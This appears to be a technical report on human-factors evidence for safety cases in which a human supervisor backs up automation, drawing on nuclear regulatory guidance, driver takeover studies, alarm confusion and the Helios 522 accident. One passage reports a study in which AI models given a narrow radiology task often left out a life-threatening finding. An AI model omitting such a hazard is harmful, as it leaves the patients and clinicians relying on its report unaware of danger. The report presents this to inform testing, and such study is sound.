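# Human-factors evidence for safety cases that rely on a human supervisor of automation

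## What a safety case claims when a person is the fallback

Many automated systems rely on a human supervisor, whose job is to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room operators supervise chemical plants that regulate themselves, drivers supervise cars that steer and brake on their own, and office staff now supervise AI systems that carry out long tasks. A company that wants to run such a system usually has to persuade a regulator, or its own safety board, that the system is safe enough. Part of its argument is often that the supervisor will notice a fault and deal with it in time. The evidence for that claim has to come from human factors, the study of how people perform with particular equipment in particular working conditions.

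The company sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are central to nuclear regulation in Britain, unlike in many other countries. A nuclear site's licence requires its holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses these cases and publishes the guidance its inspectors use, much of which concerns people. The guidance covers nuclear sites, and most of it is advice rather than law, but the questions it raises about people apply to an aircraft or a bus with little change.

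### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity, as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. An argument explains how the facts support the claim, and under what assumptions. Evidence is the facts themselves: calculations, test results, operating records and, in ONR's own list, human performance data. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and an important claim usually needs several kinds of evidence. ONR also expects a safety case to state its weak points openly. The regulator is now revising its principles, and the consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear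 facilities* (2026), keeps the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence.

When a safety case makes claims about people, the argument linking the evidence to those claims needs the most careful reading. Stopwatch timings from rested volunteers in a quiet room are facts, but it takes an argument to establish how far they apply to a supervisor in the seventh hour of a shift. A safety case can contain a clear claim and honest data with very little argument connecting them.

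### An invented example: six shuttles and one supervisor

In this invented example, a company runs six driverless shuttle buses, and one remote supervisor watches them all from a control room. About twice a year, one of the shuttles develops a fault in its brake control. An alert appears on the supervisor's screen, and the supervisor then has 20 seconds to command a stop, which applies a separate emergency brake. Each occasion on which a fault requires the supervisor to act is called a demand. In its safety case, the company claims that the supervisor will fail on at most 1 demand in 20.

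This is a recovery claim, meaning a claim that the supervisor will bring the system to a safe state after an automation fault, in time and often enough. The company's estimate of unrecovered faults depends directly on it. With two faults a year and a supervisor who fails to recover 1 in 20, the company can expect one unrecovered fault every ten years. If the supervisor actually fails on 1 in 4, it can expect one every two years, even though the shuttles are the same.

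The wording of the claim also affects whether it can be tested. When ONR's inspectors look at a safety measure that depends on human action, they may check whether it specifies what someone must achieve, who does it, when and on what prompt, where, and how. "The supervisor will monitor the fleet for faults" leaves most of that open, so nobody could design a test for it. A trial could disprove a more specific claim, such as "On a brake alert, the duty supervisor at the control desk presses the stop control for the affected shuttle within 20 seconds."

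### What changes when one link is a person

The company can test its emergency brake on a rig several hundred times and reasonably expect the same behaviour on the road. But a supervisor in a test knows that something is about to happen. In service, the supervisor's performance also depends on what human-factors specialists call performance shaping factors, including desk layout, procedures, training, staffing and whatever else is happening at the time.

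People also adapt to the automation they watch, which affects the arithmetic. ONR asks inspectors to look for what it calls human–system dependence, where people rely so heavily on automatic protection that they no longer perform their own part reliably. Guidance on road vehicles describes the same thing in safety drivers, who sit in self-driving cars during road tests as the last layer of defence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf write in *Considering human/machine interactions* that safety drivers may become less effective as the car improves. They seldom need to intervene, so their vigilance drops, and they come to expect signs of danger to be false alarms. Engineers also correct the hazards that safety drivers catch and report, so the remaining hazards tend to be the ones that drivers are bad at catching.

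So the rate of faults and the chance that the supervisor fails are linked. If better engineering cuts the shuttles' brake faults from two a year to one every two years, the supervisor will meet a quarter as many faults and may handle each one worse. The company therefore cannot assume that the chance of the supervisor failing is still 1 in 20 and claim a fourfold gain. Some gain probably remains, but the company would have to measure it.

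The classic statement of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are rare and awkward, and automation has taken away the routine work that kept the operator in practice.

Bainbridge described how a supervisor of automation loses three things needed to take over: manual skill, knowledge of the plant, and a current picture of what the plant is doing. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the plant also fades without frequent use, and people learn it properly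 only by acting and seeing the result. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn what the plant was doing, whereas someone who must take over suddenly has to act on very little information. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when, in Bainbridge's view, they need more skill than average and a lighter load. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest spending on training.

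The shuttles' stop command is a single press, so the decay of fine manual control hardly matters here, but the other two losses do. If five people share the supervisor's rota, each meets a real brake fault about once in two and a half years, and must then work out which of six vehicles is in trouble, and where it is, with no prior picture of the situation. Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier studies of process control and flight decks and does not quantify the effect, so it gives a reviewer grounds for doubting an untested 1 in 20 but no better number. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

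### Feasible and sufficiently reliable

ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) treats a human action as substantiated when evidence demonstrates that it is feasible and sufficiently reliable. An action is feasible if a person can do it with the time, information and equipment available, and sufficiently reliable if people will do it as often as the safety case needs them to.

Plant managers have long tried to keep operators attentive to a steady process by requiring them to write down readings at regular intervals and report anything odd. The operators can read the gauges, have plenty of time, and may have the normal range printed on the sheet. An inspector who watches one round will see a correct entry for each gauge. But, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A safety case that relied on the log to catch a slow drift would have evidence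 that operators are able to notice the drift, but no evidence that they actually do.

ONR's principles also set conditions that a company must meet before it may count on an operator's action. The operator must have sufficient time and adequate information to diagnose the fault. An existing facility must also have written procedures, some assurance that people follow them, and suitable training. ONR also expects an analysis of the action itself. A company could treat these conditions as a checklist, but they mostly concern whether the action is feasible, and a trained supervisor with a good procedure and enough time may still miss the alert.

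ONR does not accept an undemanding claim on the operator, such as the shuttle company's 1 failure in 20, or the rarity of the fault as a reason for less work. Even a low claim requires a demonstration that the action is feasible and that the conditions for it are adequate. People are unfamiliar with actions they seldom have to perform, so a rare fault means the company needs more analysis and more confidence. The analysis may draw on anything from a tabletop exercise to a full trial with trained crews, and ONR wants the realism of the method to match the novelty, complexity and importance of the action.

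### Why rely on a person at all?

Before the company offers any of this evidence, it has to explain why a person is doing the job. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the edition now under revision, ranks the ways of delivering a safety function. Passive measures, which work without anything having to switch on, come first. Automatic systems rank above those a person must start, and measures that consist of human action are for cases where an engineered measure is not possible or not reasonably practicable. Under a separate principle, designers should minimise dependence on people to keep a plant in a safe state or return it to one. ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022) advises inspectors that the safety case should robustly justify why the higher-ranked options are not reasonably practicable, and show that the claims on human action can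 be supported. Broadly, British safety law treats a measure as "reasonably practicable" unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

The two requirements are separate because good evidence of the person's reliability does not show whether a machine should do the job instead. Suppose the shuttle company proves that its supervisor fails on 1 demand in 20. If an automatic stop would fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and costs little, relying on the supervisor is still the wrong design.

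The justification is harder when faults develop quickly. For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) calls for safety systems that start automatically and need no human intervention. The shuttle supervisor has 20 seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the 30 minutes come from power reactors, where a fault can be hard to diagnose. ONR allows operators of simpler facilities to argue that the period has limited value for them, but they do have to make that argument. Bainbridge was stricter about failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. She wrote that they need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

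A reviewer of the shuttle case would therefore ask why the signal that raises the alert does not simply apply the emergency brake. The company might answer that the signal is often false, that a hard stop throws standing passengers to the floor, and that a person with a camera view can tell a real fault from a false one. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to support, because the supervisor now has to judge whether the alert is real as well as respond to it, within the same 20 seconds. A poorer answer would be that the company could not make an automatic stop work well enough and so gave the job to the supervisor. That answer assumes that an operator must be able to do whatever the technology cannot do reliably, which ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023) lists among the biases that inspectors should look for. The guide also singles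 out reliance on recovery in short timescales for extra scrutiny. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly say that if the safety of a road vehicle depends on certain driver behaviour, such as constant watchfulness while the car does most of the driving, designers have to find out whether people can deliver it.

### The five premises of a recovery claim

Even after the company has justified relying on the supervisor, the recovery claim must still be true. That claim is too large to test as a whole, but it has five premises that can be tested separately. In these premises, time available is the time from the first sign of a fault until recovery is no longer possible. Time required is the time the supervisor takes to notice the fault, understand it, decide what to do and act. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to that person's capacity. A mode is a state of the automation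 that determines how it behaves and what it leaves to the person.

| Premise | What the evidence must answer | In the shuttle control room |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Is the time required shorter than the time available, for slow responders as well as quick ones? | Does the stop command go out within 20 seconds of the alert? |
| Distinct alerts | Can the supervisor tell this alert from the others that the system produces? | Does anyone take a brake alert for a door alert? |
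| The urgent alert first | When several alerts compete, does the supervisor deal with the most urgent one first? | Does the brake alert win over a passenger's call from another shuttle? |
| Capacity to spare | Does the workload leave the supervisor enough attention to respond? | What happens if the fault comes while the supervisor is guiding a different shuttle round roadworks? |
| Correct understanding of the mode | Does the supervisor know what the automation is doing and what it will not do? | Does the supervisor know that this shuttle will not stop by itself? |

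All five assume that an alert arrives. Delivering it is an engineering task, and a failure there can look like human failure afterwards. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. A brake controller that presses harder as the brake weakens would do this. ONR accordingly expects automation not to fail silently, and designers to assume that people will come to rely on it when it works well.

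Even the company's modest allowance of 1 failed recovery in 20 demands requires each of the five premises to hold 99 times in 100, if the company divides it evenly among them. Recovery then fails on no more than 5 demands in 100, however the failures overlap, provided that the five premises together are enough for a successful stop. This leaves no margin for a dropped radio link.

The safety case also needs these premises to hold during a real demand, when they affect one another. A supervisor who is talking to a passenger reads the alert later, so limited capacity also reduces the time left to respond. One who believes that the shuttle is about to stop by itself will give its alert lower priority than the others. If the company times its staff when they have nothing else to do, and checks on another day, without a time limit, whether they recognise the alerts, it tests each premise under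 conditions that make the others easy to meet. Staff could succeed 99 times in 100 on both tests and still miss far more than 1 stop in 20 on the road. For this reason, ONR wants the analysis to cover the whole task and the whole sequence of events, and does not accept a judgement about feasibility and reliability that rests on individual claims alone.

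## Time available and time needed

The first premise of a recovery claim is that the supervisor needs less time than is available. For a shuttle, the time available depends on its speed, its load, the slope of the road and how quickly the brakes are failing. Engineers can calculate this, but the time a supervisor takes to notice, understand, decide and act has to be measured.

People who compare the time available with the time needed sometimes forget to say when they start counting. In 2008 the American nuclear industry drafted a paper on when a plant could rely on operators to cope with a failure of its digital protection. It listed existing operator actions with times such as "less than 15 minutes". Reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2008) asked whether those minutes ran from the start of the event or from the first indication of it. The answer can determine whether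 the safety case holds. If the shuttle company had counted its 20 seconds from the moment the brake began to fail, and the alert came 6 seconds later, the supervisor would have only 14 seconds to respond.

### The four parts of a response

In the early 1980s, the NRC paid for a computer model of reactor operators to help it judge which actions to automate. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, divides a response into observing, interpreting, choosing an option and carrying it out, which is close to the division used here. It adds a stage for recovering from errors, because an operator who first does the wrong thing may still succeed, but later.

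A typical shuttle response of 8 seconds might consist of 2 seconds to notice the alert, 3 to work out which shuttle it concerns and whether the camera view confirms it, 1 to decide on a stop, and 2 to select the vehicle and press the control. The final press is the easiest part to time but a small share of the total. A supervisor who selects the wrong shuttle and has to start again could lose several more seconds.

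Most of the disagreement is about how long diagnosis takes. The industry's 2008 paper proposed allowing one minute for diagnosis, the same as for one simple manipulation, if at least two separate alarms warned the operators and their training prescribed a single response. NRC's reviewers thought this unrealistic. They wrote that a failure of the protection system during an accident would set off a cascade of alarms, which would slow both detection and diagnosis.

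### Calculate, demonstrate, add margin

American nuclear plants have a detailed method for comparing time available with time needed. During a fire, operators may have to leave the control room and work valves and breakers by hand. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007, usually cited as NUREG-1852) helps the regulator's staff decide whether a plant may rely on such actions where it lacks the fire barriers or separation that the rules normally require. NRC applies the same two tests as ONR, feasibility and reliability. In its example, a crew that succeeds within the available time on one attempt in three has shown that the action is feasible. To count as reliable, the action must also work dependably for different crews and in somewhat different conditions.

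The plant first calculates the time available, which runs from the first indication of a fire until the damage would prevent a safe shutdown. The fire may have been growing for a while before that first indication. Since fires vary, the plant can either assume the worst, for instance that everything in the room fails at once, or model particular fires and allow for the uncertainty. If the fire could disable a piece of equipment at any moment, the plant has to assume the moment that leaves operators the least time.

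A crew then performs the action while being timed. The plant chooses an established crew at random and must not restrict the choice to those it has trained most recently. The crew starts from the alarms on the training simulator, works out what is wrong, finds the procedures and summons colleagues from wherever they are likely to be. Those colleagues fetch tools from their usual places and wear breathing apparatus if they would need it in a real fire. If a valve wheel tends to be stiff, nobody loosens it beforehand. The action is feasible if diagnosis and execution together take less than the time available. Otherwise the plant can assign more people, show that its calculation was too pessimistic, or abandon the action and protect the equipment in another way.

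To show that the action is also reliable, the plant has to allow for whatever the demonstration left out. Smoke, noise, water on the floor and a failed radio are hard to reproduce. People also differ in strength, memory and response to pressure, and crews differ in how well they work together. The plant can add time for each of these, or show that its estimate already includes enough time to cover them. The margin matters a great deal because the demonstration may have used a single crew to represent all of them. In its reply to industry comments on the draft, NRC said that a plant needs less margin if its demonstration or calculation covers more of the uncertainties.

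Comparing the time available with the time needed only works if the plant has demonstrated the difficult version of the task. In 1996 the operator of Salem Unit 2, a reactor in New Jersey, changed its emergency procedures, assuming 11.3 minutes for switching the source of cooling water after a small pipe break. The switch involved more than ten manual actions. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the company lacked adequate evidence for the worst case, in which one valve fails to close automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews it evaluated had never carried out the extra steps. The company's analysis had also left out plausible operator errors.

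### Where the factor of two came from

In 2004, while drafting a rule on these actions, the NRC asked a panel of six experts how much margin is enough. Its staff had searched for data and found none they could use directly. The panel included specialists in inspection, plant operation, fire risk and human factors.

In the first case, an operator pulls fuses so that a fire cannot open relief valves and let coolant escape from the reactor. The imagined demonstration took 9 minutes: 5 to detect and locate the fire, and 4 to brief the operator, reach the cabinet, pull the fuses and report back. The time available was 20 minutes. The six experts first estimated that real conditions might add 1 to 30 minutes. After discussion, their estimates of the added time ranged from 9 to 18 minutes, and most were close to doubling the demonstrated time. Doubling gives a total of 18 minutes, which is within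 the time available, but two experts' revised estimates gave totals of 21 and 27 minutes, which exceed it.

A quicker version of the task had a demonstrated time of 4.5 minutes. Four of the experts gave totals of nearly 3 times that, and a fifth gave more than 6 times, although the panel was rushed and its members did not all count the same steps. For a longer task of 24 minutes, their totals ran from 28 to 46 minutes. The panel finally agreed on a factor of at least 2. The NRC later abandoned the rule, and the guide keeps the factor as an example of how to think about margin, with a warning that it is not a general requirement.

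The factor of two is a considered judgement by six people about one kind of work. Their answers also suggest that short tasks need proportionally more margin, probably because a stuck door adds the same few minutes to a 5-minute task as to a 25-minute one. If that is right, doubling the time needed may leave too little margin for a task that lasts seconds.

### Minimum times for designers

Designers have to decide what to automate before there is a crew whose response times they can measure. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes a standard for this purpose, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The older edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), set minimum intervals that a design had to allow before its safety analysis could count on an operator to act. If an action was needed sooner, it had to be automatic. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator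 Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out the intervals, which are longer for rarer events.

| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor per year | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
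| Less than 1 in 100 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

Diagnosis takes up more than 70% of each total. According to Lee and colleagues, the intervals are based on simulator measurements pooled from several plants and are estimates at the 95% level, so they describe slow responses rather than typical ones. In 1995 NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety opposed using the standard to settle the regulator's long-running work on operator response times, because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. NRC eventually closed that work without new requirements. According to *NRC's Item B-17*, better training and emergency procedures, among other changes, had dealt with the concern.

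The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), has a wider scope and covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions. Tracking matters because a new procedure or a rearranged control desk can make an old timing invalid.

These intervals are all too long for the shuttles. Even the shortest total in the 1994 table, 7 minutes, is 21 times as long as the supervisor has. The company can use the nuclear method, but it needs other evidence for responses that take seconds.

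### Drivers taking back control

Much of that evidence comes from experiments in which an automated car asks its driver to take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The mean take-over times it collected averaged about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, and ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes. They were quicker when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment.

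The standard deviation here describes how much the averages differed from one another, so it greatly understates how much individual drivers differ. An earlier experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, better shows that individual variation. In a simulator, 26 drivers resumed control when the car asked them to. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, but the slowest responses took about 26 and 21 seconds respectively. Some of that delay was surely a choice, since there was no emergency, but a designer who had planned around the medians would have greatly underestimated how long those drivers took.

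Another reason to be cautious about reusing these numbers is that studies usually stop timing at the driver's first action, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic or even who is in control.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a fallback for slow drivers: the car brings itself to a stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop, but it may begin at once after a severe failure. Ten seconds is more than three times the average that Zhang and colleagues found, though it would still have been too short for Eriksson and Stanton's slowest drivers. It need not be enough for everyone, because the car can stop itself. The shuttles have no such fallback, so a supervisor who needs 21 seconds to respond has failed.

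### Why an average is the wrong evidence

Suppose the shuttle company times its supervisors and reports a median response of 8 seconds, with 20 seconds available. The claim depends on the slowest responses, and the median doesn't show how long those take.

Response times tend to have a long tail on the slow side, because people need some minimum time to respond but can take much longer. Analysts often model response times with a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The log standard deviation measures the spread. If it is 0.5 and the median response time is 8 seconds, about two-thirds of responses take between 5 and 13 seconds.

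The natural logarithm of 20/8 is 0.916. Dividing this by 0.5 puts the 20-second deadline 1.83 standard deviations above the median. About 3.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the supervisor would miss the deadline on about 1 demand in 30.

The company's claim allows 5 failures in 100 demands for all five premises together, and slow responses alone would use up two-thirds of that. If the company divides the allowance evenly among the premises, only 1% of responses may be late. With this distribution, the slowest 1% take more than 25.6 seconds, so the company would have to cut the median response time to about 6.3 seconds or reduce the spread.

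The share of late responses is sensitive to the spread of response times, which an average doesn't show. With the same median of 8 seconds, raising the log standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of late responses from about 0.1% to 9.5%. An error in the time available can have a similar effect. If the supervisor has only 14 seconds because the company started the clock too early, about 13% of responses come too late even with the original spread.

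Under the criteria in NRC's (2016) plan for reviewing human factors at nuclear plants, the mean time across the crews must be no longer than the plant had estimated. Each crew's time, including margin, must also be shorter than the time available, so fast crews cannot make up for a slow one. When the time needed is close to the time available, for example less than 30 minutes shorter, NRC expects the plant to have checked its estimate by at least two methods before the final trials.

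### When trial times are too fast

Even if the arithmetic is right, the 8 seconds is open to the objection that people in a trial expect a fault. They are watching the screen and have no reason to doubt the alert. A supervisor in service may not have seen a brake fault for two years, and may be busy with something else. Drivers also respond faster after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, which supports the objection. Trial designers can hide the faults among ordinary work, but participants still know that they are in a trial.

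If every response took 50% longer in service than in the trial, the median would rise from 8 to 12 seconds, and the share of late responses would rise from 3.3% to about 15%. Timing alone would then make the failure rate about three times the 1 in 20 that the company claims.

The usual reply is that a time margin can cover the difference between a demonstration and a real event. The NRC's method for fires adds time because it assumes that a demonstration will not fully reproduce real conditions. This works well when there is time to spare. A plant with several hours for a half-hour task can double or triple the demonstrated time and still have enough time.

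The reply is much weaker when only 20 seconds are available. If the company doubles its trial times, a supervisor has to respond within 10 seconds in the trial, and about a third of the responses in the example are slower than that. To keep 99% of the doubled times under 20 seconds, the company would need a median trial time of about 3 seconds, which leaves little time to look at a camera view. An automatic stop is probably the better design in that case.

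Doubling the measured time also doesn't protect the company if it times only one person. Suppose the true median is 12 seconds, so that 15% of responses are late. A supervisor chosen at random would have about a 36% chance of finishing in under 10 seconds, in which case the company would conclude that even the doubled time fits within the time available.

A company that relies on margin also assumes that people in service will do the same thing as people in the trial, only more slowly. But some will do something else, such as dismissing the alert as false or stopping the wrong shuttle without realising it, and they will not succeed even with five times the trial time. If that happens on 2 demands in 100, adding margin will not remove those failures.

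The industry made the opposite complaint about NRC's guide. It argued that plants already make pessimistic assumptions about how fires start and spread, and that adding further allowances for the operators makes the requirements very difficult to apply. NRC answered that the uncertainties about operators are real, but that a plant could take credit for its pessimistic assumptions if it showed which of these uncertainties they covered. For the shuttles, that would mean showing how many of the 20 seconds are already a reserve.

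The company could also base part of the margin on measurement instead of guesswork. Kozinsky and colleagues used records of real events at plants as well as simulator exercises with similar events. Shuttle supervisors answer door alerts every day, and the control system can log their response times. If the median is 6 seconds in trials and 9 in service, the company has measured a 50% increase in response time for that alert. The increase could well be greater for a brake alert, since supervisors hardly ever see one.

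## Telling one alert from another

Safety cases often use a phrase such as "clear alerts" to cover four separate properties. For a brake fault on a shuttle, coverage is whether the fault raises an alert at all, and detectability is whether the supervisor notices the alert. Distinguishability is whether the supervisor recognises it as a brake alert, and intelligibility is whether the supervisor can work out from it that the shuttle needs an emergency stop. A supervisor can notice an alert every time and still misread it, so evidence for one property does not support the others.

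ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025) advises inspectors that a reliability claim for an alarm system should cover the person who responds as well as the equipment. The company should support the claim with results from a comparable system or, if the system is novel, with trials in which people handle the alarms. ONR also points to industry guidance that limits how much risk reduction a company may claim from alarms. ONR uses the terms more narrowly than this report does. An alarm must have a defined response, while an "alert" passes on information that needs no action. The shuttles' brake alert is an alarm under ONR's definition as well as this report's.

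### Faults that raise no alert

To check coverage, engineers list the faults that need the supervisor and record which alert each one raises. They should cause each fault in a real shuttle or a faithful simulation, because design documents show only which alert ought to appear. The shuttle company's table might begin like this.

| Fault | Alert on the supervisor's screen |
|---|---|
| Sudden loss of brake pressure | Brake alert |
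| Brake weakens slowly while the controller presses harder | None until the controller reaches its limit |
| Doors fail to lock | Door alert |
| Radio link drops | Link alert |
| Camera image freezes | None |

The slowly weakening brake leaves a serious gap, because the alert may appear with much less than 20 seconds left. If 1 brake fault in 20 developed this way and nobody could stop the shuttle in time, those faults would use up the company's whole allowance of failures even if the supervisor made no mistakes. The company could add an earlier alert, or ask supervisors to spot the fault by watching, which is a much harder job.

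Such a table contains only the faults that somebody thought of. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) reports a similar gap in AI systems with a narrow task. Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models had to report all significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the OpenAI models mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% and 9% of cases and the Anthropic models in about half. The OpenAI models still completed the work-up in roughly nine cases out of ten, so they would have scored well on a test of the assigned task alone.

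For a safety case, it hardly matters why the hazard went unreported. The models' instructions are a fair explanation in another version of the test, in which Shin told them to report only the nodule and none of them ever mentioned the second finding. But a request for a detailed work-up doesn't rule out mentioning a collapsed lung.

The gap varied widely between models. In a smaller test of three stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the dangerous finding nearly every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases. Shin built the cases from templates and used AI models to judge the answers, so the percentages may not hold in a hospital. Even so, a company has reason to test the particular model it uses. If the shuttle company had an AI system watch the cameras for signs of brake trouble, it should also test whether that system reports a bag caught in a door.

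### Noticing the alert

A supervisor can miss an alert even when the equipment works correctly. One cause is masking, in which other sounds make an alarm impossible to hear. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024), masking comes from the physical limits of hearing and is a relatively neglected reason why hospital staff fail to respond to alarms. Paying closer attention would not help, and measuring the alarm's loudness in an empty room would not reveal the problem.

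Detection trials should therefore include realistic noise and work. The shuttle company could play the brake alert at unpredictable moments while supervisors answer passengers and door chimes sound. It should also include stretches with no brake alert, because interpreting supervisors' correct detections requires knowing how often they report an alert that didn't sound.

In signal detection theory, a supervisor who reports an alert that occurred scores a hit, and one who reports an alert that did not occur makes a false alarm. A false alarm is therefore the supervisor's error, while this report uses "false alert" for an alert that the system raises when there is no fault. The hit rate alone can mislead, because someone who reported a brake alert every few seconds would never miss one.

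How many alerts a supervisor detects depends on both sensitivity, the ability to tell an alert from its absence, and response bias, the readiness to report one. Suppose one supervisor detects 90% of the brake alerts and reports an alert in 10% of the stretches without one, while a colleague detects 98% but makes false alarms in 30%. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the hit position. This gives 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56 for the first supervisor and 2.05 − (−0.52) = 2.57 for the second, so they are about equally sensitive, and the second detects more alerts because of a greater readiness to report them.

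The distinction between sensitivity and bias affects what the company should change. A more audible sound or a vibrating wristband could raise sensitivity, which means more hits without more false alarms. Telling people to be more careful will often only shift their bias.

People who detect an alarm in a trial may also fail to respond to it at work. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy*, a paper on medical alarm sounds, cites a 2017 survey of incidents and near-misses linked to problems with hospital alarms. The alarm had sounded in about 40% of these cases. Some staff presumably did not hear it, while others may have mistaken it for something else.

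### The confusion matrix

To measure how well people can tell alerts apart, a company presents each alert many times and records what people take it for. The results form a confusion matrix, with a row for each alert and a column for each answer. Suppose the five shuttle supervisors hear each of four alerts 200 times in total.

| Alert presented | Answered "brake" | Answered "door" | Answered "passenger call" | Answered "radio link" |
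|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 196 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Door | 9 | 186 | 2 | 3 |
| Passenger call | 0 | 1 | 199 | 0 |
| Radio link | 2 | 5 | 0 | 193 |

The supervisors gave the right answer 774 times in 800, or about 97%. The recovery claim depends on the brake row, where they mistook the brake alert for another in 4 of 200 presentations. That 2% error rate is twice the 1% the company allows for this premise. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%.

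The company should also check who made the errors. If all four came from one supervisor, who heard the brake alert 40 times, that person mistook 1 brake alert in 10 and the other four people on the rota mistook none, so the 2% average would not match anyone's error rate.

The brake column shows that supervisors mistook 9 of 200 door alerts (4.5%) for brake alerts. If the fleet produces ten door alerts a day, they would order a needless emergency stop nearly every other day. The company would probably then tell them to double-check brake alerts, which they don't have time to do.

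The matrix has a more basic weakness. Supervisors in this trial heard the brake alert as often as the door alert, so they had no reason to expect one more than the other. In service, door alerts are far more common than real brake faults. People tend to take an ambiguous signal for the familiar one, so the 2% is likely optimistic.

### One horn for two warnings

On 14 August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, with its cabin pressure control set to manual. It had probably been left that way after an overnight maintenance check, and the pilots had not noticed. According to the *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006) by Greece's air accident board, the AAIASB, a warning horn sounded about five minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 12,000 feet. The horn meant that the cabin air had become too thin. The pilots should have put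 on their oxygen masks and stopped climbing.

On the ground, the 737 used the same horn to warn pilots who opened the throttles for take-off with the flaps or another control wrongly set. The Helios pilots briefly disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, roughly as a pilot would respond to the take-off warning, and then carried on climbing. The airline's dispatcher recalled the captain reporting a take-off configuration warning. The captain made the last radio call nearly eight minutes after the horn began, and both pilots then lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died.

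The board had to infer what the pilots thought, because the voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of the flight. It considered whether the captain, who was not a native English speaker, had understood the horn but called it by the wrong name, and judged that the pilots' actions suggested he had not. Thin air must have slowed the pilots' thinking at some point during those eight minutes, but lack of time was probably not the main problem, because a pilot can put on a mask in seconds.

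The FAA's *Boeing 737-300 Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522* lists among the design's flawed assumptions that pilots could easily tell the two warnings apart because the take-off warning was not supposed to sound in the air. Pilots heard the horn on the ground whenever they tested it before a flight, and most would never hear it as a pressure warning. The AAIASB found ten earlier reports from crews who had made the same mistake, at least for a moment. In eight of them, the crews attributed the mistake to expectations formed by training and routine flying. The reports were voluntary, so they don't show how often crews confused the warnings, but they were enough to show before the accident that the assumption was wrong.

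Boeing tried to address pressurisation problems through checklists and bulletins. It later reviewed 74 incidents from 1998 to 2004 in which the horn had sounded for cabin pressure. Over time, the passengers' oxygen masks dropped in a smaller share of these incidents, which suggested that crews were reacting sooner. This is some evidence that better procedures help. However, after the accident, the FAA ordered further changes to procedures in 2006 but still received reports of crews misreading the horn. It added a briefing before the first flight of each day in 2008, and required separate warning lights in orders of 2011 and 2013. If a company proposes to fix confusion between alerts with training, a reviewer should ask for results showing that the confusion has stopped.

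### Medical alarms that sounded alike

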